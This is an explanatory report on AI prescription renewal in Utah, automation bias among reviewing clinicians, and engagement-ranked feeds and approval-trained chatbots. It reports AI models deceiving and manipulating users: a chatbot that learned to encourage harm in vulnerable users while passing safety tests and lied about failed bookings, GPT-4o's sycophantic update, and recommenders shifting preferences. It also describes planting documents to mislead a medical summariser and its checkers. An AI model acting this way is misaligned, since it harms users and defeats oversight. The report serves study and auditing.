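The system also has only part of the patient's history. It uses a record of what pharmacies have dispensed, which does not reliably include recent laboratory results or new diagnoses. The memorandum gives the example of a recent pregnancy, which a full medical record might show but the patient might not mention. If the drug in the false trial report were on the permitted list, renewing it for a pregnant patient could look routine.

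The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, doctors would instead review prescriptions soon after the system issued them, and in the third they would check a random sample.

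Accounts differ on how large these reviews would be. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. In July doctors were still reviewing every order, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that by October the state also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August.

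Random samples are poor at catching rare failures. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors review a random 10% of all renewals. On average, ten of every 10,000 renewals the system issued would be dangerous, and doctors would review only one of those ten.

### Do doctors catch wrong advice?

Reviewing every case works only if the reviewer disagrees with the AI when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation, and also recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists.

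The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 incorrect.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
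| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 found a smaller effect with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left these unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for the other half.

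Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

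These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same advice. If the planted errors did no damage in those three, the loss in the three altered cases would be about twice as large, or 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares treatment decisions that 259 clinicians made with and without AI. When they saw inaccurate AI predictions, their accuracy fell significantly below what they managed alone. They gave more unnecessary treatment and missed more patients who needed treatment.

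An explanation from the AI may not stop a manipulated answer from misleading a clinician. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### When errors are rare

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately showed doctors wrong advice, in some of them far more often than a good product would. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much better results from a crossover trial of an AI system that reads lung tissue slides. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 readings (0.2%) and corrected a wrong diagnosis with its help in 477.

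That is a strong case for using the system, but 0.2% is a poor guide to how well pathologists resist bad advice, because the AI gave none in most readings. In 81 of the 120 readings with a wrong prediction, the pathologist gave the AI's wrong diagnosis but had already been wrong without AI. That leaves at most 39 in which the AI could have overturned a correct diagnosis. It did so in 12, or at least 31% of them, which is the more relevant rate if an attacker can make the AI wrong about chosen patients.

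There is also some encouraging evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot's reports did not detectably change what physicians wrote in their notes. However, the trial did not test how physicians respond to wrong advice.

### Citations can make wrong advice more convincing

Developers add citations so that doctors can check an AI system's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered questions alone. They then looked at an AI system's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

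Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Nobody had planted the system's errors.

The results were different when the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did.

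The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the sources. Still, the result is worrying for anyone whose summariser might retrieve a planted document, because an attacker would write it to support the wrong answer. A doctor who checked the citation for the pregnancy drug would find a trial report that matched the summary exactly.

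The barriers may not fail independently, because the same document can mislead the model and then reassure the doctor who checks the model's work.

### Helping the reviewer

A second trial with planted errors tested whether nudges could make doctors more selective about AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained clinically significant errors. Unlike in the Pakistani study, both groups saw the errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

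The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The result is promising for ordinary errors, but if an attacker also fooled the three rating models, a green light on a manipulated answer would give the doctor one more reason to accept it.

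Another approach is for the doctor to decide first and the AI to check for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied such a check across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, and the clinics' safety reports contained no case in which its advice actively caused harm. Harm appears in such reports only if somebody notices it and connects it to the advice, which is less likely when the error is subtle. Even so, a manipulated checker would have to persuade the clinician to change a decision they had already made.

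### What the barriers cost

Restricting the sources leaves some questions unanswered, or answered without enough evidence. Chanda and colleagues built a system that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could repeat a search up to three times. It rated the evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 multiple-choice questions. A wider search might have found more evidence, but it would also have given an attacker more places to publish.

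The downside of warning prompts is harder to estimate. Every case that Omar and colleagues wrote contained an invented detail, so their test cannot show how often a warning would lead a model to treat real details as suspect. A model that flagged a genuine but unusual laboratory result could delay a diagnosis.

OpenEvidence often erred on the side of caution. Jia and colleagues found that it recommended overly urgent care in 68.0% of cases where the patient could have stayed at home. It declined to give a level of urgency in 6.8% of all prompts, but never in an emergency. ChatGPT Health had overestimated the urgency of home cases almost as often, at 64.8%, yet it underestimated 51.6% of emergencies, compared with 12.5% for OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence's better results in emergencies therefore did not come mainly from overestimating the urgency of more home cases.

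An AI can affect a doctor's decision even when it gives no prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, some clinicians used a version of the AI that withheld its inaccurate predictions. This restored part of their lost accuracy, but they became more likely to undertreat patients. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

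In Utah, the main drawback of stricter limits would be reduced access to medication. The state considered requiring either a full medical record or a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy rejected this, partly because an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and they may be the people who need the service most. The office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note the reason when they decline. The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medication as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people stop taking drugs for many reasons, including price.

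Doctors spend much of their review time on requests that turn out to be fine. In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The physicians, who work for Doctronic, considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious, or almost nine in every 100 requests. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

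Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to these findings. That would save patients time, but it could also make the system more likely to approve a manipulated request. Agreement rates from ordinary patients would not reveal that change.

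## Why might ranking by engagement drift toward extreme content?

Ranking by engagement can drift toward extreme content if people react most to material slightly stronger than they are used to, and if seeing it changes what they are used to. Researchers have produced this drift in simulations, but mostly with assumptions that make it likely. Language models trained to win users' approval can go wrong in a similar way, and one such model reached ChatGPT users in April 2025.

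### How a feed chooses what to show

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the version released in 2025 selects posts. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model predicts how the user would react to each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and the software then mixes the highest-scoring posts with advertisements and suggested accounts.

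The model behind the January 2026 version predicts 15 actions, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. They include liking, replying, clicking, watching a video and lingering on a post, as well as blocking or reporting its author. The software multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight × probability of a reply) + (weight × probability of a like) + …

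*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights X published in 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published a new reply weight of 5.0. The example below shows how two invented posts would score if only the reply weight changed.

| | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 2% |
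| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.205 | 0.445 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Score with a reply weight of 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every row of scores uses the same predictions, which could all be correct. Li and Gao point out that predicting a reaction is forecasting, whereas the platform must judge what the reaction is worth. A sum like this also counts an insult and a thank-you as one reply each.

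For years outsiders could see only part of that judgement. X's 2025 code lists 30 ranking weights, all set to zero, because X kept the working values elsewhere. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports that X released working weights on 13 August 2026. Copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking the post.

### Accurate predictions, bad outcome

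The platform trains the next version of the model on people's reactions to the posts it showed them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which a recommender's output shapes the behaviour that becomes its training data. The data is skewed because it includes no reactions to posts that people never saw. If the feed has also changed someone's taste, the retrained model will learn the new taste and predict it correctly.

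Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling opens a video app. The model predicts an 80% chance that he will watch a clip about betting, and he watches it. Across thousands of similar users, 80% watch, so the model is well calibrated, but its score doesn't measure whether they are glad afterwards.

Negative feedback helps to some extent. Mick, a user who read the code X released in early December 2026, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a predicted tap on "not interested" has a weight of −55.72, compared with 0.708 for a like. That should hold back posts people dislike on sight, but it does much less about gradual change, because users whose tastes have shifted with the feed have no reason to object.

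### A toy model of drift

Suppose that every post has an intensity from 0 (bland) to 1 (extreme) and that a user's taste is a point on the same scale. The user engages most with posts 0.05 above their current taste. The feed predicts this correctly and shows only those posts. After each session, the user's taste moves a fifth of the way toward the intensity of those posts.

A user whose taste starts at 0.20 sees posts at 0.25. Their taste moves a fifth of the way toward those posts, to 0.21, so the next session shows posts at 0.26. After 50 sessions, their taste is 0.70 and the feed shows posts at 0.75, which they would probably have scrolled past on the first day.

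The operator's dashboard would look excellent, because engagement is at its maximum in every session, every prediction is right, and the posts are never more than 0.05 from what the user currently likes. A tester who compared consecutive sessions would find a change of 0.01. The drift is visible only when later sessions are compared with the user's starting point.

In each session, a user's taste shifts by the offset (how much more extreme the most engaging content is than their current taste) multiplied by the fraction of that gap their taste closes. If either is zero, their taste does not drift.

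| Offset | How far taste moves toward what the feed showed | Taste after 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | One fifth of the gap | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | One fifth of the gap | 0.30 |
| 0 | One fifth of the gap | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | Not at all | 0.20 |

These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out influences from outside the app. If friends and work pulled taste back toward 0.20 by a twentieth of the distance each session, it would level off at 0.40, where the pull and the push are both 0.01. People may also tire of intense material, which would make the offset negative and the feed milder.

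An audit therefore has to measure both the offset and the change in taste. Testers could estimate the offset by randomly varying the intensity of posts and seeing which ones people with a known history engage with most. Measuring the change in taste is harder because it requires comparing the later choices of similar people who saw different content, and ordinary engagement logs can't provide that comparison.

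### Interests that reinforce themselves

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analysed a related process mathematically. In the paper's simulation, a user has an interest score for each item, which determines the chance of a click. Suppose an item's score rises slightly with each click and falls slightly each time the user ignores it. At a score of 0, the chance of a click is 50%, so the rises and falls cancel out on average. At a score of 1, the chance is 73%, so rises outnumber falls and interest tends to keep growing. Below 0, it tends to keep shrinking. The researchers call a user's interests degenerate if they move without limit from where they started.

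One simulation study compared five ways of recommending five items at a time, over 5,000 steps. The recommender that drove users' interests to extremes fastest picked the items whose appeal grew quickest, which also produced the most clicks in the long run. The next fastest knew the user's current interests perfectly, and two that had to learn those interests from clicks were slower. Random recommendations also led to extremes, but slowly.

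So a more accurate recommender can make the problem worse. Mixing in random items usually slows the drift, but it can also speed it up by exposing which items reinforce themselves most. The more reliable remedy in this model is to keep adding new items and limit how often a user sees each one.

However, a user's interest can become extreme without the content being extreme. Jiang and colleagues' user, for example, could end up watching nothing but gardening videos. Drift toward outrage or extremism requires something more, such as the offset in the toy model. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, suggests a possible source of such an offset: insults and emotional posts get quick reactions, and the model learns that anger keeps people on the platform.

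*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Rossi and colleagues, in which a recommender repeatedly offered one user an article from either end of a debate. The user's opinion became more extreme, which increased engagement and reinforced the cycle. But the recommender had no moderate article to offer, which made this result more likely.

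### Recommenders that plan ahead

The feed in the toy model maximises engagement only in the current session. Some companies train recommenders to maximise it over a longer period, often with reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. Such a recommender can increase engagement by changing its users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

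Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. They scored each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if shown random recommendations.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences after random recommendations |
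|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest on the usual measure of engagement, shown in the first column. But judged by their original preferences, its users got nothing of value. With the penalty added, they did get value by that standard, but engagement fell by about 30%.

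Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so the recommender could do better by shifting everyone toward those preferences. The experiment shows that a recommender can find and exploit such an opportunity, but not whether real users present one. The simulation also represented preferences as directions on a circle, which has no extreme end.

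Its most useful idea for an audit may be the comparison with random recommendations in the last column. People's tastes change anyway, so a comparison with their initial preferences would count normal changes, such as those that come with growing up, as harm. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender, so they provide a baseline for estimating how much of the change the recommender caused.

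### Perhaps the feed only follows

The rival explanation is that users seek out stronger material and the feed adjusts to them. Someone who gets interested in politics before an election will follow new accounts and click on more partisan posts. The platform's logs might then show a taste that rises from 0.20 to 0.70, with recommendations to match, as in the toy model, even if the feed caused none of the rise.

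Jiang and colleagues lean toward this view. They argue that the dynamics of users' own interests determine whether those interests become extreme, and that a recommender can only speed up or slow down the process. They cite a 2015 Facebook study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

The word "only" seems to understate the recommender's role. In the paper's own model, an interest can't grow without limit if the recommender stops showing the item, so which items it repeats matters a great deal. Speed matters too, because a change that would take ten years without the feed may never happen if the person loses interest first. Each account could also be true of different people on the same platform.

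Researchers could test whether the feed responds to users' tastes or shapes them by giving a random half of users a milder feed. If the taste for extreme content grows equally in both halves, the feed was probably responding to users' tastes. If it grows less among users with the milder feed, the feed was shaping the tastes of at least some users.

### Creators and fake accounts

A feed can show posts at 0.75 only if somebody makes them, which is one of the natural limits on drift. But creators who notice that slightly stronger posts reach more people have a reason to make more of them, and this removes the limit.

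Published weights make it easier to learn what the ranking rewards. Fifteen days after X released the weights it uses, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians and marketers how native video, "reply loops" and link penalties affect promotion. A band isn't being dishonest when it asks its fans a question, but once enough people write posts to attract replies, a high reply rate is weaker evidence that anyone valued the post.

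Fake accounts corrupt the data more directly. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and 20 reply, a rate of 2%. If 30 fake accounts also view it and reply, the rate becomes 4.9%, and a model that relies on the rate will overestimate how likely the next real reader is to reply. If the platform later trains on those fake replies, they are a form of data poisoning. Real ranking models use many other signals, and platforms try to remove fake accounts, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

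X's 2023 code also directly favoured paying customers. Bekavac and Mayer found that it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer runs those multipliers. It still gives the ranking model each author's verification status, but the effect of this can't be determined from the released code.

X appears to be responding to some of this gaming. Mick reports that the platform now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that a post with the reply label earns no points for predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is active. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that publishing every such rule would help coordinated groups evade moderation.

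### Would different weights help?

Changing the weights, the obvious fix, did little in Li and Gao's simulation. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking with posts about the 2024 US election and compared the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3% shifted exposure further toward the low-credibility posts. Counting only replies and quotes helped only slightly.

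They attribute this to adding up the engagement counts, which lets many likes and reposts make up for a lack of replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, low-credibility ones averaged 1.6 replies and high-credibility ones 2.1. The provocative post in the example above, with its many replies, is therefore not typical of misinformation in general.

Li and Gao propose reducing a post's whole score if the model predicts few replies and quotes. At the stricter settings, this cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%, a modest gain that assumes people go on posting as before. Creators could respond by writing posts to attract replies, and posts that start furious arguments would easily avoid the penalty because they draw many replies.

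### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can write its own material without relying on creators to supply it. If developers train it on thumbs-up ratings, it may learn to write whatever gets them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging such behaviour, although the original model had almost always behaved well in those conversations.

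The researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged the harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) showed no difference from the original model. As with the fifty drug questions, an average over all users would hide the failure, and the standard tests probably did not include the cues the chatbot was responding to.

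Safety measures worked less well than the researchers expected. Adding conventional safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, however, the chatbot trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking.

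The users were simulated, and the researchers described the vulnerable ones to the chatbot as gullible or dependent, though the targeting also appeared without that description. Real vulnerable people might give weaker cues or different ratings, so a company can't infer from the 2% figure how small a group its own chatbot could learn to target.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over an audience. For each news article, product or political candidate, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different characters, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, on the audience's stated reasons. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or misleading claims.

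| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen3 8B | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Elections, Qwen3 8B | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales, Qwen3 8B | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

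The paper's abstract highlights the first row as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. That figure is correct, but the absolute rise is about three percentage points, and Llama's rate fell in the same task. The Qwen sales result fits poorly with the idea that dishonesty wins customers, because misleading claims increased while the audience barely preferred the new pitches. Some of the errors are small, such as a post that raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80.

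Harmful content, including populism and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both training methods. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which confirmed part of the gain in persuasion. El and Zou did not run that check for social media posts, so those results rest on a simulated audience.

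### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

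The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and chose to rely on the positive results. It has since called that decision "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the results look good.

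OpenAI caught the problem within days, probably because the change affected so many conversations. A model that flattered only a vulnerable 2% of users would have produced far fewer complaints.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Optimising for long-term satisfaction would penalise advice that people come to regret. But in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that planned further ahead had a stronger incentive to change its users. Someone who has come to depend on flattery may report being satisfied for years, so later approval can't be the only measure of whether a chatbot has served them well.

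## Do real recommendation feeds push people toward extreme content?

Real feeds can show people angrier and more partisan material than they would otherwise see, but researchers have found little evidence that recommendations grow steadily more extreme the longer someone watches. The clearest amplification is on X, where experiments have also modestly shifted some users' political views or their feelings about opponents. On YouTube, recommendations mostly matched people's existing tastes or were milder, at least after the company changed its system in 2019. TikTok's feed can fill with one subject within 200 videos, and European regulators now object to that kind of repetition.

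### Four ways to audit a feed

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes an algorithm audit as querying a system repeatedly and inferring from its outputs how it behaves. A feed's main input is user behaviour, which researchers can script, copy from a real person, or get from volunteers.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
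|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Run automated accounts with scripted tastes | What the platform offers someone who behaves that way | Few real people may behave that way |
| Replay bots | Give several bots one real user's history, then have some follow only recommendations | Whether recommendations are more extreme than the user's own choices | Earlier recommendations may have shaped the history |
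| Donated logs | Record what volunteers see and watch | How often people reach extreme content, and from where | No record of what they would have watched without recommendations |
| Feed experiments | Randomly change what real users see | Whether the feed changes behaviour or opinions | Most last only days or weeks |

Replay bots are a paired test because they share a history and differ only in what they do next. But only an experiment on people can show whether a feed changes anyone's mind, and even that will usually miss slower effects, such as creators adapting their posts to the ranking.

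### What researchers found on YouTube

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube changed its recommendations the following year, and later claimed that the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation it had recommended had fallen by half. The best-known academic audits came after that change, so they can't show whether Tufekci was right about the earlier system.

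Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded each puppet's homepage and had it follow the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. They scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on which well-known partisans the people who shared it followed on Twitter.

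The homepages matched the accounts' politics. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and a very-left one for 58.0% of the very-left accounts. But the videos hardly became more extreme along the trail. The average score of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched went from 0.77 to 0.79, and the average for very-left videos watched by very-left accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79. These averages had little room to move, because they cover only videos that were already very partisan. The share of very-right videos is more informative, and it did not climb steadily either. For very-right accounts, it was 70% above its starting level after one step but only 37% above it after twenty.

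Haroon and colleagues also used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share declined. Yet 36.1% of the accounts were recommended at least one of them, which is close to the 33% expected from a 2% chance at each of twenty steps.

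In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used donated logs of 1,181 US adults' browsing in the second half of 2020. They measured how often participants watched "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists. About 15% of participants watched an alternative channel at least once, and 6% watched an extremist one. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

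The researchers then counted "rabbit holes", which they defined strictly as visits where a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching and did not subscribe to any channel of that type. Only 0.01% of video visits qualified, though 3.0% of participants had at least one. Most viewers of alternative and extremist channels had sought them out. People who already subscribed to an extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of extremist views, and about half of all visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube. Hostility to women, measured in a survey two years earlier, strongly predicted who watched.

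*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) directly compared recommendations with users' own choices. The researchers took 125 real viewing histories, mostly from people who watched far-right channels, and had four bots replay the first 60 videos of each. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, choosing the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.

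On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than the real user's. The gap was small for centrists and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long far-right history.

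### Why the YouTube studies seem to disagree

More than a third of Haroon's accounts were recommended a problematic channel, while only 3% of Chen's participants fell into a rabbit hole. Most of this gap probably comes from what the researchers measured. Haroon's accounts had watched only political videos and accepted every recommendation, whereas Chen's participants mostly watched other things and could ignore YouTube's recommendations. Haroon's team also counted every recommendation that appeared, while Chen's counted only those people followed.

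The definitions of extreme content differ too. Haroon's lists include channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside QAnon and white identitarian ones. Chen's list of alternative channels includes Joe Rogan's, which received 21.8% of the time participants spent on that category. Removing Rogan from the list would make the measured audience noticeably smaller without any change in what YouTube recommends.

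Hosseinmardi and colleagues' result is compatible with both. They compared recommendations with what the viewer would have chosen, whereas Haroon's team measured exposure. A recommendation can be milder than what a committed far-right viewer would have picked and still be more partisan than what most people watch.

Demand is an imperfect benchmark, however, because earlier recommendations may have helped create it. If YouTube recommended an extremist channel to someone in 2018 and they subscribed, Chen's strictest count would exclude every later extremist video that YouTube recommended to them. The replay bots have the same problem, since the real user was also shown recommendations while watching. Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound and acknowledge that the people most open to extremism may have been radicalised before 2019.

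### Do slanted recommendations change minds?

Showing someone a partisan video does not necessarily change their opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants used a site that resembled YouTube and chose up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more. For half of the participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other half were offered two from each side.

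The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero, but one of the three experiments found shifts to the right of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

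The fourth experiment tested escalation directly by assigning people to videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Liu and colleagues had to build the escalating sequences themselves because the real recommendations they collected did not escalate. They report no substantial effect on attitudes in this experiment either.

These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube converts large numbers of viewers in an evening, but they are much weaker evidence about gradual drift. Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average, and the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. In the toy model of drift, steps of 0.01 per session added up to a large change. These experiments would probably have missed a real effect of that size, though nobody has shown that small shifts in opinion add up in this way.

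### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Evidence of amplification is stronger for Twitter (now X). Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

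The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Rating | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
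| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The two feeds differ most in how angry their political tweets are, and the difference is substantial. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the engagement-based feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time.

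The last two rows show that participants slightly preferred the ranking's tweets overall and disliked only its choice of political ones. But they did not want the extra political content they were engaging with, so it is hard to argue that the ranking was simply following their considered wishes. The study covers what the ranking selected in one month, so it can't show whether anyone's feed became more extreme over time.

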